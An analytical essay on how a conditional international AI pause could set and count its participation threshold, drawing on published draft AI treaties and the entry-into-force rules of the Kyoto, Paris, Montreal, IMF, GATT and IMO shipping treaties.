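# Counting participants in a conditional AI pause: fixed baselines, certifying bodies and disputed counts

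## The conditional pause and its participation threshold

A conditional pause is a commitment to halt specified AI development that takes effect only when enough others have made the same commitment. The participants could be states acting through a treaty or the companies that train the largest AI models. Either kind of agreement needs a participation threshold, which is the number of participants that must join, or the share of some quantity they must together hold, before the commitment binds anyone. Treaties usually set it in an entry-into-force clause, which specifies how many ratifications bring the treaty into legal effect. No treaty pausing AI development is in force, and the published drafts give the threshold little attention.

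The case for a conditional pause starts from how little a lone pause might achieve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, estimate the time gained in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China together, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Companies face the same problem over shorter periods. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that every week that one company holds back, rivals can ship a better model and take customers, investors and researchers, so none wants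 to slow down first.

Public argument about pausing AI often conflates a unilateral pause with a joint one. In Scott Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, an opponent keeps objecting that China will race ahead, and a supporter keeps answering that China would also stop training new models under the proposal. Alexander favours a joint pause and argues against a unilateral one, which he labels SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it, Alexander worries that a global pause probably won't happen, and that if the companies most concerned about safety have already stopped, the world loses its best chance of getting through without one. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is unlikely, but doubts that stopping first would lose that chance. He expects reasonable forms of stopping and raising the alarm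 to help on the margin even if no agreement ever comes, and he thinks racing wastes valuable time.

A company that makes a conditional promise keeps its position until the threshold is met, so the promise would avoid the loss that worries Alexander, but it would not address the lost time.

How well a participation threshold works depends on what the parties want. Suppose each party would most like everyone to pause, would accept a general race as second best, and most fears being the only one to stop. A threshold prevents that last outcome, because a signatory gives up almost nothing until enough others have signed. Scher and colleagues see the situation roughly this way, calling the race lose-lose and the incentive to cheat illusory. But a party may instead prefer to race while everyone else pauses. A low threshold lets that party stay out and do so. A threshold that can't be met without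 that party prevents this but gives it a veto, and it may still join and cheat.

### From a promise to a rule

If a company simply announced that it would pause once its rivals did, it would have to decide whether they had, usually on ambiguous evidence. A rival might stop its largest training run but continue smaller ones. From outside, a data centre that trains a new model can look much like one that serves an existing model to customers. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to the chips to verify how they are being used.

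In 2026, as Rodriguez recounts, OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. The pause covered only that run, and OpenAI went on to release Astra although the testers had told it they could not tell whether the model was safe. A competitor that had made a conditional promise to pause could have decided whether this triggered the promise based on whether it wanted to stop, without breaking its word.

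An entry-into-force clause means the parties don't have to make this judgement themselves. It specifies what counts as joining, normally the delivery of a ratification document to a depositary (the state, organisation or official that receives ratifications and notifies the parties when the treaty enters into force). It also sets the total required and often adds a delay of some weeks. Once the total is reached and any delay has passed, the obligation begins on the same day for everyone who has joined, whatever each believes about the others.

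### Counting parties and counting weight

The participation threshold can be a count condition, which requires a minimum number of parties, or a weight condition, which requires the parties together to hold a minimum share of some quantity. A party's weight is the share it adds when it joins, and the denominator is the total against which the shares are measured.

For example, three parties might hold all the relevant computing capacity, with A holding 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The treaty could set its participation threshold at two parties, 55% of capacity, or both.

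| Who joins | Combined share | Two parties? | 55% of capacity? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60% | no | yes | no |
| B and C | 40% | yes | no | no |
| A and C | 70% | yes | yes | yes |
| A and B | 90% | yes | yes | yes |

With the count condition alone, B and C could start a pause that leaves A, which holds 60%, free to carry on. If only the weight condition applied, A would meet the threshold by itself and enter the unilateral pause it had refused. Requiring both conditions prevents both results. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, combined the two conditions, with weight measured by emissions. The count of two matters here only because A holds more than 55%. If A held 50%, the weight condition alone would require a second party.

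The chosen percentage also determines who can block the pause. A party is decisive if the remaining willing parties cannot reach the threshold without it. If everyone else is willing and the weight condition is *q*, a party is decisive when its own weight exceeds 1 − *q*. At 55%, only A is decisive, because only A holds more than 45%. At 75%, A and B are decisive. At 95%, all three are, so C can block the pause as effectively as A with only a tenth of the capacity.

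### Commitments and conduct

A threshold can be based on commitments received or on conduct carried out, and the two totals can differ widely. Suppose A and C ratify, so that commitments cover 70% of capacity and meet a 55% threshold. If C has stopped all its chips but A has stopped only half of its own, conduct covers 40% of capacity, which is too little to meet a 55% threshold based on conduct.

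Commitments are far easier to count than conduct, because a depositary needs only the documents. But a party can ratify the agreement and still hide chips. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject voluntary submission of chips as a basis for trust. Counting conduct would address that suspicion, but it would require some party to stop before the agreement bound anyone, which the condition is meant to avoid.

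A middle option is to phase in the obligations. Ratifications could trigger a duty to declare data centres and open them to inspection, and the ban on training could follow once inspectors had confirmed enough capacity. Scher and colleagues sketch a similar sequence, in which the United States and China exchange confidential information on data centre locations and capacities before accepting limits on training.

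"Idled" can also be a misleading measure of conduct. The MIRI draft bans large training runs and certain research, but owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models in monitored facilities. A conduct threshold for such a pause would count capacity under monitoring, because counting only chips that are switched off would miss most of the compliance.

### Computing capacity as the weight

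Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is the obvious candidate for the weight. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC fabricates them on machines made only by ASML. Inspectors can therefore start with sales records. Large sites are also hard to conceal. Scher and colleagues write that facilities with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually have a substantial footprint, electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature. Research talent and algorithms matter too, but they cannot be seen in satellite images.

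The H100-equivalent is a unit for comparing the computing capacity of different chips. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the MIRI text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines it as the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The draft sets the threshold for monitoring clusters at 16 H100-equivalents, but it does not use the unit to weigh participants. There is a serious objection to extending it to that purpose.

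A party's weight is its share of world computing capacity, but the danger may not depend on shares. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number as well as their proportion of the world's stock. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a total that a thousand H100s working at half their rated speed would reach in a little over three weeks. A party with a very small fraction of world capacity could therefore stay outside the pause, leave the weight condition comfortably satisfied, and still carry out a prohibited run. Better algorithms make this problem worse, since Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year.

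So a compute threshold is a poor test of whether a pause is safe, but a better test of whether the major competitors have joined, which is what a state afraid of pausing alone wants to know.

### Activation in the published drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty with an explicit activation clause. It would prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulate those trained with more than 10^21. Under Article XIII, the treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, and for each later party 30 days after that party ratifies. The UN Secretary-General would be the depositary. Under Article XII, parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

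This is a count condition of two with no weight. Any two states could bring the treaty into force, including two with no large data centres. A low number would let the annual review conferences and the talks on an international agency begin early, but it gives no protection to a state that will pause only alongside its rivals. That state would have to withhold its ratification until theirs arrived, and the rivals could reason the same way. If it ratified early and they never followed, it could leave only by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the withdrawal would take six months.

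Article XIV of the MIRI draft of November 2025 schedules a review conference three years after "entry into force", but the closing articles set no condition for entry into force. The text ends with Article XV, on duration and withdrawal. MIRI's summary covers all fifteen articles and mentions no participation threshold. The annotated version on the book's website, in a copy from April 2026, replaces the American and Chinese governing structure with a 15-member council, but its closing articles also set no condition for entry into force.

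The omission may matter less than it seems for the version led by the United States and China. MIRI frames that version as a bilateral agreement that other nations join later, so in practice the threshold is that both countries take part. Holdouts then have no say in whether the pause begins, and they face export controls on chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action against facilities developing superintelligence. This design suits two governments that have already decided to act together better than it suits a wider group in which each member is waiting to see who else will join.

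### Pause commitments in 2026

Several heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if others did. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and every country would pause. "I think so," he answered, adding that the coordination would be hard. Liron Shapira replayed the clip on his podcast in *Special Report*. Read literally, the condition requires unanimity, so any developer in the world could block the pause by refusing to join. Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question, and no company had committed to anything.

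In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The text, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

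Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September and called on AI companies, including his own, to slow their work. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes Amodei's plan as starting with independent safety reviewers inside companies, followed by coordinated standards within democratic countries and eventually global agreements. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

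None of these statements specifies how many rivals must join, or what share of compute they must hold. The closest thing to a written condition is in OpenAI's safety framework. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI revised it in 2025 to let itself relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. One competitor's release can therefore loosen OpenAI's rules, but no published threshold obliges OpenAI to pause when enough other companies do.

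A working clause would have to settle several questions that these statements leave open. The first is which figures the treaty should use, and whether they should stay fixed after signing. In the example above, A and C reach 70% because A holds 60%. If A really held 44% and B 46%, A and C would reach 54%, just below the 55% threshold, and nobody would have to stop. The clause would also have to settle who has the authority to declare that the parties have reached 55%, who decides if B disputes the count, and whether training stops in the meantime.

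## Kyoto's fixed table and other weights set in advance

Before any country ratified the Kyoto Protocol, its negotiators had settled which emissions figures would be used to decide when it entered into force. The protocol set emission targets for the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the 1992 UN climate convention, including Russia and several other formerly communist states. Under Article 25, it would enter into force on the ninetieth day after at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including Annex I countries that accounted for at least 55% of all Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

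Governments keep revising their estimates of past emissions, so naming a year does not by itself fix a weight. Paragraph 2 of the article, reproduced in full in the Parliament of Australia's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2008), therefore defines the 1990 total as the amount that Annex I parties had communicated by the date of adoption, 11 December 1997. It counts only figures from their first national communications, the reports that each country owed under the convention. This is a frozen baseline, a set of weights that later data cannot change.

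The United States had earlier proposed measuring the share of world emissions, while Norway preferred 75% of Annex I emissions. Raúl Estrada, who chaired the talks, at one stage drafted an absolute threshold of three billion tonnes of carbon, a little under half the world's emissions. A worldwide total would have needed official figures that developing countries had not yet submitted, and Estrada warned that inaccurate and missing data would make any emissions threshold hard to define. The negotiators limited the denominator to Annex I and used each government's own reported number so that nobody could later challenge the figures.

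### The table and its legal standing

The convention's secretariat printed the figures as an annex to its report on the Kyoto conference (UNFCCC, 1997). For each of 34 parties, the table lists an amount in gigagrams (thousands of tonnes) and a percentage rounded to one decimal place. The total is 13,728,306 gigagrams, or about 13.7 billion tonnes. The figures exclude emissions and removals from forestry and land-use change because countries had reported those in different ways.

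The protocol's Annex A lists the gases and economic sectors covered, and Annex B lists the targets, but neither contains these weights. Article 25 does not mention the table, and a printed edition of the *Kyoto Protocol* reproduces it with a notice that it is not part of the treaty. Strictly, a country's weight was whatever it had communicated by 11 December 1997, and the table was the secretariat's record of those communications. If the secretariat had misprinted a figure, the country could presumably have relied on its original report.

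Changing the rule itself would have been much harder, because parties can amend the protocol only at a meeting of its parties, which could not convene until after entry into force. The protocol therefore offered no way to alter the weights while they still mattered.

Ukraine, Lithuania, Slovenia and Croatia took on targets under Annex B but had not reported in time. They are missing from the table, so their emissions counted neither in the total nor in the ratifiers' share, though any ratification by them still counted towards the 55 parties. The *Kyoto Protocol Status of Ratification* (2003), a running tally from November of that year, lists ratification dates for Lithuania and Slovenia but no percentages. Waiting for the latecomers could have taken years, since Croatia had still submitted neither an inventory nor a national communication almost three years after Kyoto (UNFCCC, 2000).

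### How two refusals created decisive parties

A country could keep Kyoto's 55% threshold from being met by refusing alone only if it held more than 45% of the weight, and no Annex I country held that much. The United States held 36.1%, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Australia 2.1%.

Estrada had chosen the number partly for this reason. When ministers were considering 75%, he insisted on a footnote warning that one party would have a veto, by which he meant the United States. He then proposed 60%, and finally 55%. In the closing session Canada asked for 65% and Japan for 60%, but Estrada ruled that there was no consensus for a change. Under Canada's figure, the protocol could not have entered into force without the United States, because all the other countries in the table together accounted for 63.9%.

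Even with a 55% threshold, some pairs could have blocked the protocol. The United States and Russia together held 53.5%, which left 46.5% for the other countries. The 15 countries then in the European Union held 24.2%, so the United States and the EU could also have blocked it. The EU and Russia could not have, because the other countries held 58.4%.

Each refusal makes the remaining parties more powerful. If the willing parties together hold a share *W* and the threshold is *q*, any of them with a weight above *W* − *q* is decisive. With all 34 parties willing, that margin was 45 percentage points. Without the United States it fell to 8.9 points, and without the United States and Australia it fell to 6.8.

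| Countries that stay out | Share held by the rest | 55% reached? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% | yes |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | yes |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2% | no |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | no |
| United States, Australia and Russia | 44.4% | no |

United Nations depositary records show that the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998 but never ratified it. Australia signed in April 1998 but did not ratify until December 2007, nearly three years after the protocol entered into force.

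It is tempting to describe Japan as decisive first and Russia as decisive afterwards, but the arithmetic doesn't quite support that. Russia was decisive as soon as the United States was out. Japan, with the United States out and everyone else in, was not decisive, by about a third of a percentage point. Australia's absence closed that gap. With only 2.1% of the weight, Australia could not have blocked the protocol itself, but by staying out it gave Japan the power to do so. From then on Japan and Russia each had a veto, and Japan gave its up first by ratifying in June 2002. (Germany, at 7.4%, was also decisive on paper, but it ratified alongside the rest of the EU.)

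Japan's veto also depended on the table's omission of Ukraine, which nobody could correct afterwards. Ukraine later reported about 700 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for 1990, more than the United Kingdom. If that figure had arrived in time to count in the total, and Ukraine had ratified, the parties other than the United States, Australia and Japan would have held 55.5% rather than 53.2%, enough to proceed without Japan. Russia would still have been needed, since the others would have reached only about 47% without it.

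### From 55 ratifications to 55 per cent

Fiji ratified first, in September 1998, and many of the countries that followed were islands or developing countries with no weight in the table. Iceland became the 55th party on 23 May 2002, which satisfied the count condition. Of the 55, only Romania, the Czech Republic and Iceland had any weight, and together they held 2.5%.

The share then rose quickly. Norway ratified on 30 May, and the EU's members and Slovakia a day later, which took the share to 27.4%. The European Community also deposited its own instrument, but under Article 25(4) it did not count in addition to those of its members. Japan brought the share to 36.0% on 4 June. After Poland, Canada and several smaller countries had joined, it stood at 44.1% at the end of 2002, and Switzerland raised it to 44.4% in July 2003.

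The share stayed there for sixteen months. By November 2003 the protocol had 120 ratifications, more than twice the number required, so a higher count could not help. Ukraine ratified in April 2004 without adding anything to the share, and even Australia's ratification would have left it at 46.5%. Kyoto did not name the states whose ratification it required, as the nuclear test-ban treaty does, but by this stage it needed Russia's ratification much as if the text had named Russia.

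Russia's ratification on 18 November 2004 brought the share to 61.8%, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

The November 2003 tally gives the share as 44.2%, but the amounts in gigagrams produce 44.4%. The compiler apparently added percentages the secretariat had already rounded. Article 25 defines the total as an amount of emissions, so the unrounded figures would presumably have prevailed in a dispute. The discrepancy did not matter here because the protocol was more than ten points short of the threshold. It could have mattered if only the United States and Japan had stayed out, because the margin would then have been about the same size as the discrepancy.

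### Four other ways of fixing weights

The *Paris Agreement*, the 2015 climate treaty, needed 55 parties accounting for 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions to enter into force. By then developing countries had submitted official figures, so the drafters could use a global total, which Kyoto had lacked, but they had to accept data of very different ages. The UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* (2015) lists the weights, which are based on each party's latest report as of 12 December 2015. The American figure is from 2013, the Chinese from 2005 and the Indian from 2000, and the figures for Guatemala and Tanzania are from 1990. Five parties, including Libya and Somalia, have no figure at all. According to a note under the table, the total is not an accurate estimate of global emissions and is only for deciding when the agreement enters into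 force.

Some entries look wrong. Sierra Leone's emissions in 2000 are listed as 365 million tonnes, more than Spain's in 2013. Niue, a Pacific island with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, is listed with nearly as many emissions as Iceland. The freeze applied to these entries too, but they were too small to affect the result, since Sierra Leone's share was just under 1%.

China's entry was a more serious problem, because an old figure for a fast-growing country understates its share. The table gives China 20.1%, the United States 17.9% and the EU 12.1%. If China's real emissions had been 50% higher than the figure for 2005, its share would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% it would have needed to block the agreement alone. The 55% threshold could therefore be met despite a large error in the biggest entry, if the other large emitters were willing to join. The agreement took effect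 on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, set a base year for measuring consumption but did not list the consumption figures. For the protocol to take effect, *Article 16*, published by the UN Environment Programme, requires at least eleven ratifications from parties representing at least two-thirds of estimated global consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The article refers to no table and does not specify whose estimate to use. It also sets 1 January 1989 as the earliest date the protocol could take effect and requires the parent convention on the ozone layer to have met its own entry condition.

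An estimate of this kind is good enough when the parties are well above or well below the threshold. In a close case, two competent experts could use the same year and disagree about whether the threshold had been met. No such dispute delayed the Montreal Protocol, which entered into force on the earliest date it allowed, but its article would have done little to resolve one.

The founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) negotiated the weights used to decide when its treaty would enter into force. The 1944 Articles of Agreement required the signatures of governments holding 65% of the quotas listed in Schedule A of the treaty. A quota was the sum a country agreed to subscribe, and it also affected the country's votes and access to loans. Economic statistics informed the bargaining, but once the delegates had agreed on the quotas, they could not be proved wrong by new statistics.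 The agreement entered into force in December 1945.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), concluded in 1947, also set its weights in an annex, with a much higher threshold. An early draft would have required acceptance by a stated number of governments, but a working party preferred a percentage of trade. The 1947 text, digitised by the National Library of New Zealand, required acceptance by governments whose territories accounted for 85% of the signatories' external trade. The drafters calculated the percentages in Annex H by averaging trade in 1938 with trade in the latest twelve months available, presumably because the war had made the years in between a poor guide.

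With a threshold of 85%, governments holding more than 15% of the weights could block the agreement. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which shared one entry of 10.9%, and Canada, with 7.2%, could have done so together. Governments later replaced the weights, so even a table inside a treaty stays fixed only until the parties agree to change it. The revised annex, in the Organization of American States' copy of the *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, uses average trade from 1949 to 1953. Which shares apply depends on whether Japan had joined before enough governments accepted. The threshold stayed at 85% in the text published by the World Trade Organization.

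The parties never reached it. GATT operated under a Protocol of Provisional Application. A 1948 amendment recognised governments applying the agreement provisionally as contracting parties, and provisional application lasted until a new trade agreement replaced the old one in the 1990s. The terms on which governments joined explain the failure better than any argument over trade statistics. According to SUNS's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994*, those terms included applying Part II of the old agreement only as far as their existing legislation permitted. Governments would presumably have lost that latitude by accepting the agreement definitively, so they had little reason to hurry.

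A conditional pause with staged obligations could stall in the same way. Parties might prefer the early duties, such as declaring their data centres, to the later ban on training, and never supply the ratifications needed to trigger the ban.

| Treaty | Weight | Date of the data | Location of the weights | Share required | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | Annex I carbon dioxide emissions | 1990, as reported by 11 December 1997 | Conference report | 55% | February 2005 |
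| Paris | Global greenhouse gas emissions | 1990 to 2013, as reported by 12 December 2015 | Conference report | 55% | November 2016 |
| Montreal | Global consumption of controlled substances | 1986, estimated | No table | Two-thirds | January 1989 |
| IMF | Negotiated quotas | 1944 | Schedule A of the treaty | 65% | December 1945 |
| GATT | Signatories' external trade | 1938 and latest twelve months; later 1949–1953 | Annex H of the treaty | 85% | Never definitively |

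### Whether the freeze prevented disputes

An advantage of Kyoto's method is that it fixed the figures for the entry count while the data continued to change. A UN compilation from 1998 already gave American emissions in 1990 as 4,960,432 gigagrams, 3,410 more than in the Kyoto table. The revision was tiny for the United States but larger than Iceland's whole entry. Such changes could come every year, because Annex I countries had to submit annual inventories covering every year from the base year onwards (UNFCCC 2007). If Article 25 had referred only to emissions in 1990, each new inventory would have raised the question of which version to use. Paragraph 2 settled that question in advance, and no dispute over the entry percentages seems to have followed.

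This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count was not close to the 55% threshold either just before or just after Russia ratified. Before, the share was 44.4%. To reach 55%, the countries that had already joined would have needed 1990 emissions about 53% higher than they had reported, with everyone else's unchanged. After, the share was 61.8%, and American and Australian emissions would have had to be about a third higher to bring it below the threshold. No plausible revision was that large. Updated 1990 figures would probably have put the treaty over the threshold on the same day, so we can learn little from Kyoto about how a fixed table would perform in a count decided by half a percentage point.

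The freeze did not extend to the emission targets either. The amount a country could emit from 2008 to 2012 was its base-year emissions multiplied by its percentage in Annex B, and then by five for the five years. Unlike the entry weight, this base covered other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide, and countries could use 1995 as the base year for some industrial gases. Some formerly communist countries could also use an earlier base year. Poland's weight came from 1990 but its target was based on 1988, and Hungary's target used an average of 1985 to 1987.

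These bases could still change long after the entry table was final. According to a proposal for EU ratification published in the Official Journal of the European Communities (2002) in March 2002, the base-year emissions of the Community and its members would not be definitive before the protocol entered into force. When those members ratified two months later, they knew they were adding 24.2% of the entry weight, but they did not know the final amounts that would be used to calculate their own targets.

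Under Article 3.7, a country where land-use change and forestry had been a net source of emissions in 1990 could include emissions from land-use change in its base, which would raise its allowance. When Australia ratified in December 2007, it declared that it was eligible for this rule. This did not affect its earlier weight of 2.1%, because the entry table had left out land use altogether. Croatia's later formal dispute over its base year also concerned its target.

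A government had a continuing financial reason to argue over its target, but little reason to argue over its entry weight unless the count was very close. This helps to explain why the arguments arose over targets. Australia's target was 108% of its base, so each million tonnes added to the base allowed it to emit another 5.4 million tonnes over the five years. Adding the same million tonnes to its entry weight would have raised that weight by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

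Kyoto kept the figures for counting entry separate from those for setting targets, so countries could keep disagreeing over targets without reopening the question of whether the protocol was in force. The IMF's founders used a single figure, the quota, to determine both a country's weight in the entry count and what it would pay and receive as a member. Negotiators of a conditional pause would face the same choice if it allowed each party to keep using some computing capacity. If a party's allowance and its weight both depended on its declared capacity, every state would have a reason to contest the entry figures, even when there was no doubt about whether the threshold had been met.

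## Thresholds counted on current figures

Many shipping treaties use a floating baseline, whereas Kyoto's negotiators fixed the weights before any country ratified. The treaties' thresholds are shares of the world's merchant fleet, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency under which states negotiate these treaties, calculates the shares from current fleet data when it makes the count. A state may therefore add more weight by ratifying this year than it would have added last year, and the weights of states that ratified long ago keep changing too.

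The unit is gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's enclosed volume, and each ship counts for the state whose flag it flies, wherever its owner lives. Panama and Liberia each have more than 15% of the world's tonnage under this rule. If an owner moves a ship to another state's register, its tonnage then counts for that state.

Current figures suit treaties that wait a long time for ratifications. States adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention in 2004 and met its threshold in 2016. By then, a table of fleets fixed in 2004 would have been twelve years out of date. A shipowner deciding in 2016 whether to buy equipment wanted to know how many current competitors would have to buy it too.

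### The ballast water recount

Ships take on water for stability and discharge it elsewhere, along with the organisms in it. The Ballast Water Management Convention requires ships to remove those organisms or make them harmless. It was to enter into force twelve months after it had been ratified by at least 30 states whose fleets together made up at least 35% of world tonnage.

By late 2015 the required number of states was no obstacle. Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified in November, bringing the total to 47. When Indonesia ratified on 24 November, IMO's Secretary-General announced that the parties might have reached the required tonnage, according to ABS (2015), a society that certifies ships.

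He could not yet be sure, because IMO relied on a commercial data company, IHS Maritime & Trade, for its fleet figures. As IMO (2015) explained, IHS normally supplied them twice a year. IMO used the 31 December figures for treaties and the 30 June figures to help set each member state's financial contribution to IMO. States had until 31 October to confirm their tonnage, but the deadline for setting contributions was so tight that IHS could not always verify the June figures before sending them.

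On 16 December, IMO released the 2015 contribution figures, which included unverified data. Based on these figures, the parties appeared to have passed 35% by a very small margin. Industry sources told Seatrade Maritime (2015) that the difference was as low as 0.02% to 0.03%. In a world fleet of about 1.21 billion gross tons, that is roughly the size of one or two of the largest container ships.

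The Secretary-General, Koji Sekimizu, asked IHS to verify all the tonnage as it had stood when the three states ratified. Until IHS finished, shipowners could not know whether the rules would apply from 24 November 2016. In mid-January, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* (2016) put the share at no more than 34.56%. ECO Magazine's *IMO* (2016) reported a final figure of 34.35% as of 31 December 2015.

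The share had therefore fallen by about two-thirds of a percentage point, more than twenty times the margin by which the treaty had seemed to pass the threshold. Some of the fall may have come from real changes in fleets, since IMO knew that some parties had gained ships and others had lost them between June and November. The published totals don't separate these changes from corrections. Either could have decided the result, so a rule that required only "current" tonnage would have left room to dispute both the date and the data.

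IMO avoided a wider argument by leaving financial contributions unchanged after the recount and by not using the contribution figures to decide whether the convention was in force. A state could therefore have one tonnage figure for its financial contributions and another for the treaty, much as Kyoto's parties had separate figures for their weights toward entry into force and their targets.

### Finland's fraction of a per cent

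A few more ratifications brought the parties close to the threshold again. In *Finnish ballast water convention approval to trigger global ratification*, the trade journalist Sam Chambers expected Finland's 0.14% of the world fleet to raise the total to 35.01%. That result was not guaranteed when Finland acceded on 8 September 2016. Its transport ministry said in a statement carried by PortNews (2016) that IMO would calculate the tonnage that month, and that the date the convention took effect would depend on the calculation.

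IMO (2016) announced a total of 35.1441%, with 52 parties. That was 0.13 percentage points higher than Chambers had expected, a difference almost as large as Finland's share. Newer fleet data would explain the difference. The convention entered into force on 8 September 2017.

If Finland still held about 0.14% in the final count, the other 51 parties together held about 35.00%. Finland's share is available only to two decimal places, so we can't tell whether the others were just below the threshold or had already crossed it. They may have crossed it during the summer as ships changed flags and the world total changed. A floating threshold can be crossed on a day when no state acts, whereas Kyoto's could be crossed only by a ratification. The ballast water convention's twelve months ran from the day the conditions were met, so a crossing of this kind could have made the convention start earlier.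 IMO treated the conditions as met on Finland's accession, and nobody seems to have disputed this.

### More members, smaller share

A group's share falls whenever the rest of the world grows faster than the group, and new members may not make up the loss. IMO's figures for the Hong Kong Convention, a 2009 treaty on the safe recycling of ships, are an example. One of its conditions is that the parties hold 40% of world tonnage.

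In September 2021 the Hong Kong Convention had 17 parties. IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2021) puts their combined fleet at 426.9 million gross tons, or 29.77% of the world fleet. Maritime Cook Islands' *Entry into force of the Hong Kong Convention 2009* (2024) reproduces a later IMO circular that lists every party's fleet as IMO counted it in June 2023. By then the fleet of the same 17 states had grown by 4.9%, to 448.0 million tons, but the world fleet had grown by 9.5%.

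| Parties counted | Their fleets (million gross tons) | World fleet (million gross tons) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 states, 2021 count | 426.9 | 1,433.9 | 29.8% |
| The same 17, 2023 figures | 448.0 | 1,570.7 | 28.5% |
| Adding Luxembourg and São Tomé and Príncipe | 449.2 | 1,570.7 | 28.6% |
| Adding Portugal | 469.9 | 1,570.7 | 29.9% |
| Adding Bangladesh and Liberia | 719.5 | 1,570.7 | 45.8% |

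On the 2023 figures, 19 members held a smaller share of the world fleet than 17 had held two years before. Portugal's 1.3% only brought the group back to its earlier share.

If the members' total grows by a fraction *g* and the world's by a fraction *h*, the members' share is multiplied by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*). Here that multiplier was about 0.958, so the original 17 lost about one and a quarter percentage points, and newcomers had to add more than that for the group's share to rise above its starting level.

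The tonnage needed to reach 40% also kept rising, from 417 million gross tons on the 2011 figures to 574 million on the 2020 figures. A group whose fleets just met the threshold on the 2011 figures and then stayed the same size would have held only 29% on the 2020 figures.

Those increases came from a world fleet growing by less than 4% a year, and AI computing capacity has grown much faster. If the world total doubled in a year while the participants' capacity grew by half, their share would fall from 55% to about 41%, even if none of them had left.

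### An agreed formula for recycling capacity

The Hong Kong Convention also requires at least 15 states and a minimum capacity for recycling ships. The parties' "combined maximum annual ship recycling volume" over the preceding ten years must be at least 3% of the tonnage of their combined fleets. That phrase could mean the group's best single year or the sum of each state's best year. The second reading gives a higher total unless all the states had their best year in the same year.

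IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee settled the question in July 2009, two months after the treaty was adopted. IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2009) invites the Secretary-General to take the figures from a particular table in *World Casualty Statistics*, an annual Lloyd's Register-Fairplay publication. He is to find each state's highest total in the ten-year period and add those totals together.

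Using each state's peak year from the past ten makes the weights less volatile, since one slow year at the scrapyards cannot reduce a state's contribution. The weights can still change, because a peak year drops out after ten years and a new peak can replace it at any time.

IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry into force conditions* (2014) was published when only three states had joined. It calculated that any two of India, Bangladesh, China and Pakistan would more than satisfy the recycling condition. A state could check its own figure by sending the data company a list of the ships it had recycled, so states could correct mistakes years before anyone knew whose ratification would be decisive.

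IHS Fairplay took over the named publication in 2009 and replaced the printed version with an online product in 2012. By 2023 the data came from S&P Global. IMO kept using the data as the supplier changed, which seems to have caused no trouble. But the committee's resolution had no provision for the publication disappearing or a successor changing its methods.

Under the formula, a state with many ships and no scrapyards still makes the recycling condition harder to meet by joining, because the denominator is the members' own tonnage. In 2021 the 17 parties had a recycling capacity of 13.95 million gross tons, equal to 3.27% of their fleets, which was enough to meet the condition. On the June 2023 figures, the 20 parties that had joined before Bangladesh and Liberia had almost the same capacity, but their fleets had grown, and the ratio of 2.97% was too low.

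Bangladesh and Liberia both acceded on 26 June 2023. Bangladesh had much recycling capacity but few ships, while Liberia had the world's largest fleet but no recycling.

| Joining the other 20 parties | Share of world fleet (40% needed) | Recycling ratio (3% needed) | Both met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29.9% | 2.97% | no |
| Bangladesh alone | 30.1% | 5.04% | no |
| Liberia alone | 45.6% | 1.95% | no |
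| Both | 45.8% | 3.31% | yes |

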